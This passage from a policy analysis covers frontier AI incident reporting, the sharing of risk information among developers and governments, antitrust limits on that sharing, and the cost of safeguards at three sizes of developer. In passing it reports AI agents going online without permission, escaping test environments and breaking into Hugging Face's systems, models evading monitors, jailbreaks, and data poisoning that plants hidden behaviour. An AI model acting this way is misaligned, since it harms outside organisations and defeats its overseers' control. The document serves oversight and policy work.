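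The usual solution is to require a warning first and an explanation later. Operators of American nuclear power plants must notify the regulator of an emergency within an hour, but have 60 days to send a written report on many reportable events. Similarly, under Europe's Code of Practice, a developer sends a first notice, then updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

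### How much to report

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, starts from the fact that the public learned of the summer's incidents from the companies involved, outside researchers and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

GovAI makes seven recommendations. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Developers would have to make their agents easier to trace, preserve specified data and produce plans to fix failures. Somebody would check that they carry out those plans and that the lessons reach other developers. Governments would try out a safe harbour, a promise not to punish companies that report early and candidly.

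The case for making incident reporting cover tests and internal use is very strong after the Hugging Face incident. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compared frontier AI with nuclear power and aviation and recommended legally mandated reporting, but only for models after deployment. That limit looked reasonable in March 2025, but it would have left a serious gap sixteen months later, because the main cause of the Hugging Face incident was a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

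Near misses are more difficult. Anthropic's figures support the Frontier Model Forum's worry that trivial reports would bury serious ones. If each of the more than 21,000 agent actions that Anthropic blocked in August 2026 counted as a near miss, the company alone would send the government about 700 reports a day. CAISSI, which the October practices name as a recipient of voluntary reports, has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

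But near-miss reporting does not have to mean reporting everything. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and breaks their design into seven choices:

- the policy goal
- who reports, and to whom
- which types of incident count
- how far a risk must have materialised
- whether reporting is compulsory
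- whether reporters stay anonymous
- what happens after a report

GovAI and the Forum disagree mainly about how far a risk must have materialised before reporting becomes compulsory. A government can set a high threshold for compulsory reports and still accept voluntary reports of much smaller events.

American aviation has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. An airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident and of certain other events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands safely. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can voluntarily report less serious problems to a separate system, which receives around 100,000 reports a year. Its analysts read the reports, remove the names and send out warnings about hazards.

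The aviation example supports GovAI on the main point, since an event can be worth a compulsory report even when nobody is hurt. It also partly supports the Forum's position, because the compulsory list is short and specific. A comparable list for AI might include an agent that reaches the internet from a closed environment, gains administrator rights outside its task or disables a monitor. Under such a list, OpenAI would have had a reportable incident in late May, when an internal team saw agents going online without permission. Most of Anthropic's 21,000 blocked actions would probably not qualify.

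Officials might not have understood such a report in time to prevent the break-in. But a duty to report would also have meant that someone at OpenAI with the authority to sign a notice to the government had to read what the team had seen. OpenAI's leaders evidently did not know enough about it in July.

### Who receives the reports and who investigates

Developers will be more candid if the agency that receives their reports can't use them to prosecute. In aviation, NASA runs the voluntary reporting system, although the Federal Aviation Administration is the regulator. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

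NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the White House task force will develop a system for early warnings from laboratories and set up a committee to coordinate law enforcement with the Justice Department and the FTC. The FTC's chairman helps to lead the task force. Clayton has called for candid dialogue with developers, but he will probably get less of it if any early warning could start an investigation.

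GovAI's safe harbour would help if it is narrow. It should protect a developer that promptly reports a mistake, but not one that ignored the same warning three times or hid what it knew. It also should not prevent victims from claiming compensation. Hugging Face, for example, had to investigate an intrusion that was not the fault of OpenAI's customers or Hugging Face's own users, and it should be able to recover the cost even if the government has promised leniency.

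Tracing agents would help victims most, but it may be the hardest recommendation to carry out. If the agents' traffic had carried a mark identifying their developer, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it noticed the intrusion, and the Philadelphia police could have discarded the tip. The mark would work for a form sent directly from a developer's test system, but it would be less reliable for agents like those in the Hugging Face case, which sent their requests through other companies' services and used other people's accounts.

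CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended in 2024 that governments combine compulsory reporting, voluntary reporting and reporting by the public. A channel for the public would be useful because victims sometimes notice an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. However, victims can report an AI incident only if they recognise it as one. CSET also proposed an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

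The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was unusually open, but OpenAI controlled much of it. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI's outside lawyers, and OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to assess how the models had behaved. GovAI says such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. The EU's rules don't require an outside investigation either.

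An independent board would cost money and compete for the few specialists developers want to hire, so it would have to choose its cases, perhaps starting with those in which agents entered another organisation's systems. It would be most useful for questions about management, which a company has good reasons to answer vaguely. OpenAI's report reconstructs the agents' actions almost to the minute, but the company says it is still examining the working practices behind its response. An outside investigator could interview the people on duty on 27 June, find out why they let the test continue and whether they thought they were allowed to stop it, and publish the answers.

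## Sharing risk information with competitors and government agencies

A report to government helps other developers only if someone passes the warning on to them. If OpenAI had shared what its staff knew in late June 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta might have checked their own test environments sooner. All four companies had signed an agreement to exchange such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, but the public does not know whether OpenAI sent one that month.

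### Inside the Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The founders of a sharing group have to decide who may join, what members may share and what recipients may do with it. They also need someone to protect members' secrets and keep the exchange within competition law. American industries often exchange security warnings through a membership body called an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Some ISACs have few members. *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative* (McCann, 2026) reports that eight large communications companies, including AT&T and Verizon, founded one in May 2026.

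The Forum's agreement of March 2025 covers even fewer companies. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, still counted only six members in his testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. The agreement allows members to share three categories of information, each of which could also reveal something commercially valuable to a competitor.

| What members may share | Examples | What else a competitor might learn |
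|---|---|---|
| Flaws in models | Jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's refusals), poisoned training data | How the developer's safeguards work |
| Threats to models | Likely attackers, their methods and the traces they leave | Where the developer's defences are weak |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model can help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own | How good an unreleased model is |

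Recipients may use the information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security: detecting threats, looking for weaknesses in their own systems, building safeguards and monitors, testing models, preparing for incidents, doing safety research, writing internal safety rules, and training models in ways that fix known safety gaps. A company may therefore add jailbreaks shared by a rival to its own safety tests, but may not use them to make its chatbot more appealing. This limit is hard to enforce because an engineer who reads that a competitor's unreleased model can run a long cyberattack unaided will still know that this is achievable when planning the next product.

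The Forum acts as the intermediary and built the legal and technical systems for the exchange, which are meant to protect intellectual property and keep members within competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noted that the public had very few details of how the sharing worked. The Forum has since published the categories and permitted uses of shared information. It has not said how soon a member should send a warning, or what happens to a member that fails to send a warning or misuses one.

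### Results without numbers

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. It added that the exchange had helped the Forum develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that either a student or an attacker might ask. In May the Forum called its first-year results promising and credited the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

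Neither account gives the number of warnings the members exchanged or describes a specific case. Some secrecy is necessary because attackers could use a published jailbreak. But the Forum could publish three figures without revealing any attack: the number of warnings, the share that led a recipient to change something, and the typical time from discovery to repair. Until it does, outsiders know only that members shared information and found it useful. The audit of the White House commitments gave companies credit for Forum membership, which is even weaker evidence.

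In its February update, the Forum also said it intended to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. It repeated this intention in May, but there is no public sign that the pilot has begun. At the end of June, the Forum's web page on the agreement, *FMF Information Sharing*, listed no later news.

### What reaches the government

CAISI, the federal testing centre, had agreements with five laboratories by May 2026 and had completed more than 40 evaluations. The first two agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, give the centre access to major models before and after release and let it suggest safety improvements. Each agreement is between the government and one company. If CAISI finds the same weakness in two laboratories' models, it is well placed to warn the others, if its agreements allow it.

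The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a broader channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) that would spread warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. When Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, gave an update in February 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft memo was circulating among agencies, officials were considering several designs and there was no timetable. By early December no federal agency had announced a launch. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) describes a body with the same name, separate from the federal plan, that is headquartered at an association of information-sharing organisations in Florida.

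*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's information sharing and analysis centre (IT-ISAC), argues for using existing ISACs instead of creating a new one for AI. They already have members and procedures, and a power company would not have to join another group. But an ISAC for power companies has little reason to know why a model suddenly became good at finding software flaws. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls for an AI-ISAC that connects frontier developers with national security agencies, so that each can share intelligence about foreign attacks on models with the other.

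In July 2026 the White House announced another channel, Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that people find with AI. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI companies, security firms and infrastructure operators will use it to avoid duplicating one another's work. CISA and the Treasury put its software into service later that summer. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the software checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes qualifying reports to CISA's existing disclosure system.

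The Gold Eagle clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software. If an AI model finds a security flaw in a hospital's database, the clearinghouse can help get it fixed, but it isn't designed to tell Google that one of Anthropic's models has learned to evade a monitor. The White House task force could fill that gap, and in November 2026 it discussed national standards for sharing cybersecurity information. But its public plans leave out CISA, the agency that usually deals with infrastructure operators. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the group could struggle to work with those operators as a result.

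### Why companies hold back

A company that warns its rivals pays for the warning, while the rivals get most of the benefit. Suppose two developers each discover one serious jailbreak a year. Learning about the other's discovery saves a developer $3 million in research and repairs. Sharing its own costs $1 million in staff time, legal review and lost advantage.

| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
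| **A shares** | Both gain $2 million | A loses $1 million, B gains $3 million |
| **A keeps quiet** | A gains $3 million, B loses $1 million | Neither gains anything |

A is $1 million better off not sharing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither shares, and each forgoes the $2 million it would have gained if both had. A rule that only members who contribute can receive information would solve this, because each developer would then choose between gaining $2 million and gaining nothing. The group would still need to judge the quality of contributions, because members could otherwise qualify by sending trivial information.

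Fear of punishment is harder to fix with a membership rule. A frank warning to competitors could later become evidence in an investigation or a lawsuit. If that risk raises the expected cost of sharing by $3 million, to $4 million, each developer loses $1 million even when both share. In a similar point about trust, the Forum says that sharing soon loses its value if members expect it to bring penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage.

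Economists Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) studied these incentives in ordinary computer security. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, they found that companies in a sharing arrangement spend less on their own security, though total security may still rise. For example, a developer might spend $10 million a year looking for flaws and receive warnings as useful as another $4 million of its own spending. Cutting its spending to $7 million would leave it with $11 million worth of protection, but cutting to $5 million would leave it with $9 million worth, less than it had before sharing. Gordon and colleagues also found that, without suitable incentives, each company will try to use the others' work and contribute nothing.

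Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, sharing and security spending reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more when the companies' products are close substitutes. The leading AI models are close substitutes for many customers, so fierce competition does not necessarily prevent sharing. The benefits also grow with company size, so small developers would gain less.

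The two models differ on whether a rival's warning replaces a company's own work or makes that work more productive. For AI it probably does both. A warning about a jailbreak saves the recipient from having to find it, but someone still has to fix the AI system. Neither model accounts for the harm that an AI-assisted attack would do to people outside the companies. Companies have as little reason to consider that harm when they share warnings as when they pay for security.

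### Competition law and the requested exemption

Competition law gives companies another reason for caution. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, including those to fix prices or divide a market. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

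Felstead thinks most safety cooperation, including joint testing and the exchange of incident reports, would probably survive an antitrust challenge under the rule of reason. The danger is that companies will share commercial information along with a warning. Rivals that learn one another's release dates or pricing plans can compete less aggressively without making a formal agreement. Of the Forum's three categories, capabilities of concern carries the most risk, because warning competitors about an unreleased model reveals what is coming.

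Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to break competition law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted companies from that law when they exchange information to protect computer systems. A warning about hackers who are trying to steal model weights should qualify, but a finding that a model can help someone make a pathogen probably does not. The exemption may also lapse, as CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November 2026 that the law was due to expire in December.

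In 2026, AI companies requested an antitrust exemption for a purpose other than sharing risk information, and sources describe that purpose differently. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow frontier model development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver he asked for as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes the purpose as developing safety standards together. The difference matters because a shared safety test is much easier to defend in court than an agreement to slow development.

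According to Felstead's analysis of a pause in AI development, a company doesn't violate antitrust law if it stops by itself or because a law requires it to. But if competitors agree to stop when a model crosses a danger threshold, a court might treat this as an agreement to limit output and rule it illegal without weighing its benefits. Having an independent auditor apply fixed tests would strengthen the companies' defence, but one company's failed test would still halt its rivals' work.

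Existing law gives such an agreement only limited protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their venture can limit damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. But the act excludes several kinds of agreement restricting what members sell, and Felstead doubts that it covers pauses. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also calls the protection partial.

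The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies might use safety to keep competitors out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* found similar scepticism among other current and former officials, though they accept that companies may cooperate on genuine safety work. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. According to PYMNTS, some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

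The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, consulted competition experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance. The Chamber does not say how many experts replied. One cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Another warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards under the cover of safety.

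Guidance should be enough for the exchange of warnings. The Forum could use the Justice Department's existing business-review process to ask whether the department would challenge a planned exchange. A favourable answer would not bind state governments or private plaintiffs, but Mondaq notes that courts may find such guidance persuasive. The case for an antitrust exemption is stronger if governments want developers to slow down together. Even then, a law requiring the slowdown would remove the antitrust problem without leaving the companies to set the terms of the slowdown.

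### Evidence from older sharing groups

Few measurements exist of what sharing achieves, even in industries with long experience of it. Much of the public evidence describes what members share. For example, Trinity Cyber belongs to the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies. Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, writes that Trinity contributes several thousand traces of attacks each week and receives other members' traces and unpublished research. Brown works for Trinity and was writing on the alliance's website. The figure doesn't show how many attacks the sharing prevented.

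*Helping Hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring the value of sharing. It studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a free volunteer group with more than 4,000 members, which published a list of malicious web domains. Most of the list came from sources the security industry already had. Existing systems had already detected 58 per cent of all the domains when the coalition listed them, but only 25 per cent of those related to the pandemic. The coalition therefore added the most on its own subject, which supports the Forum's narrow scope. The result is weaker evidence about how large a group should be.

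Small members often pay lower fees. The financial industry's ISAC, for instance, charges according to a member's size. They spend more on the time of someone who can read the warnings and act on them. Suppose a small developer in the earlier example has a tenth as much business at risk, so each warning is worth $300,000 to it. If it joins six companies that each share one discovery a year, it receives warnings worth $1.8 million. Sharing its own discovery still costs $1 million, so it gains $800,000. If only three of the six warnings apply to its models, it loses $100,000. A group that wants small members may therefore have to let them give less than they receive.

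Sharing risk information with competitors and government agencies ranked second in importance among priorities for AI security in an exercise that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states. The researchers interviewed senior specialists, then asked 14 people from industry, government and civil society to score the most promising priorities at a workshop. Seven other experts judged how difficult each one would be. Sharing ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness, a score that combined importance with the effort required and how far others were already doing the work. It probably ranked lower on this measure because rivals and agencies have to agree before sharing can start, whereas one organisation can build an online library of security advice, which ranked first.

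The scores are informed judgements from a small group. The researchers treated voluntary sharing and incident reports as one priority, so the ranking doesn't show which of the two the experts valued more. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, and two of them own shares in the company. Another contributor co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring agents. The paper lists the recommendations that could bring these companies business, which include standards for security testing, ranked second in cost-effectiveness, but not information sharing. Any bias would therefore be more likely to have pushed sharing down the list than up.

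### Developers outside the group

A developer outside the Forum has to find on its own the flaws that members can learn about from each other. It may also attract more attackers, because if six members block a jailbreak in the same week, the people using it will look for a model on which it still works. xAI trains frontier models but isn't a member, and by one count its safety team had two or three people.

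Small companies need some of the same warnings. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. An attacker who puts such documents on a public website can affect any developer that trains on its pages, including start-ups outside the Forum.

One argument for a small group is that specialists at six companies who know and trust one another can speak more freely than those at sixty, and can more easily work out who leaked a secret. The details they share may also be dangerous, such as the exact wording that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen. If each recipient had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking such details, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 per cent with six recipients and 70 per cent with sixty. The true figures are unknown, but the risk grows with every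 member, and small companies may be easier to break into.

This argument applies much more to instructions for an attack than to defences against it. A developer can warn others to check the servers that supply their test environments without explaining how its agents escaped through one. It can share a filter that recognises a dangerous request and restrict the request itself to a few specialists. The Forum has a similar plan to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. An attacker could study a filter for gaps, so recipients would still need to protect it.

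Keeping the group small could create a legal problem. If members gain an advantage from information that a competitor cannot get, the competitor may complain of being shut out. Mondaq advises companies to check whether a collaboration would exclude competitors in this way before they set it up. The group could more easily defend refusing an applicant if it published its criteria for joining, including security requirements that match the sensitivity of the information.

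Other groups are starting to include outsiders. Gold Eagle includes developers of open-source models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, though officials did not name them. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). It may therefore reach many companies that the Forum does not, but its size will also make it harder to handle the most dangerous details safely.

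Mistral and Cohere, which are also outside the Forum, signed the Paris Call of November 2026 alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories promised early warnings but that it is unclear how anyone will enforce this. xAI and Nvidia are among the six signatories of the White House accord, who agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company can help write standards at these meetings without receiving confidential warnings about new jailbreaks.

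Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists guidelines for reporting incidents and qualifications for auditors among the authority's intended tasks. As of September, the founders had not settled the membership rules, and some people in the industry feared that open-source developers would have little say, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. If the authority decides what developers must report and the Forum decides who receives the warnings, a smaller company could have to follow rules written by its largest competitors without receiving the information they share.

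## Budgeting for the safeguards at three sizes of developer

The financial burden of the safeguards on a smaller developer depends on which costs shrink with the size of the company. Only some items have published prices, so a budget has to rely on assumptions for the rest.

### Fixed costs and costs that grow

| Item | About the same for every developer | Grows with users | Grows with the model's capability |
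|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A minimum team for testing, security and legal work | People who review suspicious accounts | Specialists in biology, hacking and loss of control |
| Evaluations | Standard automated tests | | Harder tests and trials with human participants |
| Outside testers | A basic audit | | A deeper or continuous audit |
| Secure infrastructure | An isolated test environment and its logs | Filters that screen conversations | Defences against hostile states |
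| Legal and reporting work | The safety framework and regular filings | Reports of misuse | A risk assessment for each new danger |
| Membership fees | The annual fee | | |

If the number of conversations doubles, the cost of screening them roughly doubles too, but so does the income from customers. Income doesn't rise in the same way with costs that grow with a model's capability. A model that can break into other companies' computers needs a strong test environment however many users it has.

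### What tests and testers cost

Automated safety tests can cost little to run, but checking their results by hand can cost much more. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 750 tasks, such as ordering food and booking travel, while simulated attackers tried to make them misbehave. Model fees came to about $1,500, or 29 cents per task for each agent. That excludes the time of the two people who checked every automated judgement. If each person spent three minutes per judgement and was paid $30 an hour, the checking would add $15,750, more than ten times the model fees.

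Building a test can also be cheap, if researchers' pay is again left out. The model fees for *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a set of 150 safety tests for coding agents, came to $1,224.

The price of an evaluation also depends heavily on the model. In *EarthVerse* (2026), which tests scientific knowledge rather than safety, the same evaluation cost $43 with the cheapest model and $3,272 with the most expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine sets of agent tasks. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Repetition is worth paying for when a model rarely succeeds at a harmful task. If it succeeds once in 20 attempts, a single run has a 5 per cent chance of revealing the danger, and eight runs have a 34 per cent chance.

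Trials with human participants cost far more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with only the internet and others with leading AI models as well. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the organisers puts the cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year. The models didn't significantly improve success on the three core tasks combined, which surprised many experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so the result was soon out of date.

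SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a set of biology questions for testing models at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. METR gives $0.4 million for one well-known set and $2.9 million for another. Once a set exists, running it on a new model costs a fraction of that.

Hard cyber tests can be expensive because a tester may have to buy serious, unpublished flaws to find out whether a model can exploit them. The head of one testing company told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

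The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumes that outside specialists charge $3,000 a day. At that rate, the three weeks that a METR employee spent attacking Anthropic's monitoring system would cost $45,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit lasting from several weeks to a few months, $1 million or more for a deeper one, and several million dollars a year for continuous access.

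The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to these figures. AVERI, the nonprofit behind it, wants outside auditing to become universal, as Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI*, so it has reason to hope that audits are affordable. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents the businesses that would pay, gave a similar figure for AI audits, "hundreds of thousands of dollars." Its comments are cited in *required evaluations*, a page from NTIA, a US government agency.

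### The worked budget

Suppose three developers have annual revenue of $50 billion, $500 million and $20 million, and each buys the same basic set of safeguards.

| Fixed item | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Four evaluation researchers at $460,000 | $1.84 million | Published pay, assumed number |
| Six security staff at $300,000 | $1.80 million | Assumption |
| Two legal and reporting officers at $220,000 | $0.44 million | Published pay, assumed number |
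| One trial with human participants | $1.90 million | Price of the biology trial |
| One basic outside audit | $0.45 million | Middle of the published estimate |
| Automated tests of nine versions of a model, run eight times | $0.32 million | Price of similar tests |
| Secure infrastructure | $0.75 million | Assumption |
| Membership of the Frontier Model Forum | $0.50 million | Estimate from the Forum's revenue |
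| **Total** | **$8.00 million** | |

The pay figures for researchers and legal officers come from The Future Society, converted from euros and rounded. The researchers' figure was the highest advertised salary it found and excludes benefits and office space. Four of the six security staff keep watch around the clock, and the other two run access controls. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't publish its fees, but its *Our mission* states that member companies fund it, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $3 million in the latest year. Divided equally among six members, that is $500,000 each, though the actual fees may be unequal.

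The same $8 million weighs very differently on the three companies:

- $8 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.016 per cent of revenue
- $8 million ÷ $500 million = 1.6 per cent
- $8 million ÷ $20 million = 40 per cent

The other two kinds of cost need more assumptions. Suppose the costs that grow with users are 1 per cent of revenue. Suppose also that the largest company has 5,000 employees and trains frontier models, the middle one has 500 and trains models slightly behind the frontier, and the smallest adapts a published model without adding any dangerous ability.

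As their models become more capable, the two larger companies raise their security staff to 5 per cent of employees, the low end of Anthropic's 2025 estimate. The largest company hires 244 more people for $73.2 million, and the middle one hires 19 more for $5.7 million. The largest also replaces its basic audit with a continuous one for $5 million and buys ten unpublished software flaws at $75,000 each. The middle company pays $1 million for a deeper audit and buys two such flaws.

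| | $50 billion company | $500 million company | $20 million company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Costs that grow with users | $500 million | $5 million | $0.2 million |
| Costs that grow with capability | $78.5 million | $6.4 million | None |
| **Total** | **$586.5 million** | **$19.4 million** | **$8.2 million** |
| **Share of revenue** | **1.2%** | **3.9%** | **41%** |

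The total for the largest company is certainly too low because it leaves out alignment research, the computing power for that research, and delays such as OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026. If OpenAI has about 200 safety staff and pays each $460,000, their salaries alone cost $92 million a year. The total for the smallest company is probably too high, because a company that size would not buy the whole set of safeguards.

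### Changing the assumptions

The $20 million company couldn't join the Forum, because members must show that they have the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It could make do with two researchers, two security staff and one legal officer, and pay an outside firm to watch its systems overnight. With the same audit and infrastructure, its fixed costs would fall from $8 million to $3.37 million, or 17 per cent of revenue. This assumes that the overnight contract costs $200,000, that the company pays a tenth of the cost of a shared human trial, and that it tests one version of its model instead of nine.

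Costs also depend on location, since salaries in San Francisco are usually two to three times the European equivalent, according to The Future Society. If the small company's five specialists earned half as much, its fixed costs would fall to $2.5 million, or 12.5 per cent of revenue. That is still a large share, but the company could perhaps afford it if investors expected the business to grow.

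The assumption about user-related costs matters most for the largest company. If those costs are 5 per cent of revenue instead of 1 per cent, the three totals in the table become 5.2, 7.9 and 45 per cent. In relative terms, this brings the largest and middle companies much closer together and hardly affects the smallest. Doubling the fixed costs, by contrast, adds 0.016 percentage points to the largest company's burden and 40 points to the smallest's.

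Revenue can also be the wrong measure of what a developer can afford. A start-up might raise $500 million to train a frontier model and earn only $20 million in its first year. The basic set of safeguards would cost 40 per cent of its revenue but only 1.6 per cent of the money it had raised, so their cost would not keep it from the frontier. A company that adapts someone else's model usually has no such capital, so revenue is a fairer measure for it.

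Much of the disagreement about what the EU AI Act costs developers comes from comparing compliance costs with development budgets of very different sizes. The Future Society estimated that a strict draft of the law would add between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent to the investment needed for a large general-purpose model. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000, or as much as 17 per cent of development costs. The 17 per cent figure appears to apply to a much smaller product. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) cites an official European study that put annual compliance costs at €29,277 for an AI product costing €170,000 to develop, which is about 17 per cent.

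Neither percentage covers the full set of safeguards. The Future Society counted only the extra work the draft law would require and left out the testing companies already did. It also used its low result to argue for stricter rules.

### How long the paperwork takes

Even the cost of filling in forms is hard to estimate. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) examined a California privacy rule that requires companies to assess the risks of handling personal data. The official study estimated that this would take each company 120 hours in the first year. Rinehart prompted three AI models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT gave 90 to 250.

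The hourly rate is uncertain too. The official study used $56.40, the simple average of the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers. Rinehart found that cybersecurity consultants charge about $148. The first-year cost ranges from $5,076, using the lowest estimate of hours and the official rate, to $85,840, about 17 times as much, using the highest estimate and the consultants' rate.

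Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate such costs. That may be true, but the AI models' answers are weak evidence for it, because nobody measured how long a real company took. The models could have repeated complaints about regulation from their training data. Official estimates have also been wrong in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 government review that found one agency had understated a burden by as much as $270 million and another had overstated one by more than 12 million hours.

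The second rule Rinehart examined, a federal proposal from the Biden administration, is closer to frontier AI. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the government every quarter. The official estimate works out to 333 hours per company if the rule covered 15 companies. The estimates from ChatGPT, Grok and Claude were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours, respectively.

These differences would hardly change the worked budget. Even 1,140 hours at $148 an hour come to about $169,000, less than the pay of one legal officer in the budget. Misjudging how many specialists a developer needs, or what security its model requires, would change the total far more than misjudging how long it takes to file a report.

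### PerceptIn's overrun

PerceptIn, a start-up that makes small self-driving vehicles, greatly underestimated the cost of compliance for a pilot project. According to Wu and Liu, a European city invited the company to run the pilot and asked for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios. PerceptIn had budgeted 20 person-days and $10,000 but spent 400 person-days and $200,000, because each answer from its engineers led to another round of questions.

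The company had similar trouble elsewhere. In China, where there was no established testing procedure, it spent $25,000 a month on a site for tests and demonstrations. In Japan, it spent $500,000 over two years on preparation and publicity to win officials' confidence. Wu and Liu report that, overall, compliance cost an average of $344,000 per project, 2.3 times the average spent on research and development. They call this a "compliance trap", in which start-ups face costs they didn't foresee and can't afford.

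Wu was PerceptIn's chief operating officer and Liu its chief executive, which gave them access to figures outsiders couldn't see but also an interest in describing the rules as a burden. They don't show how they calculated their $344,000 average, and the three costs they describe average $333,000. They also count a marketing campaign as a compliance cost, although it presumably helped to attract customers too. Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back* is another version of the same account, so it adds no independent evidence.

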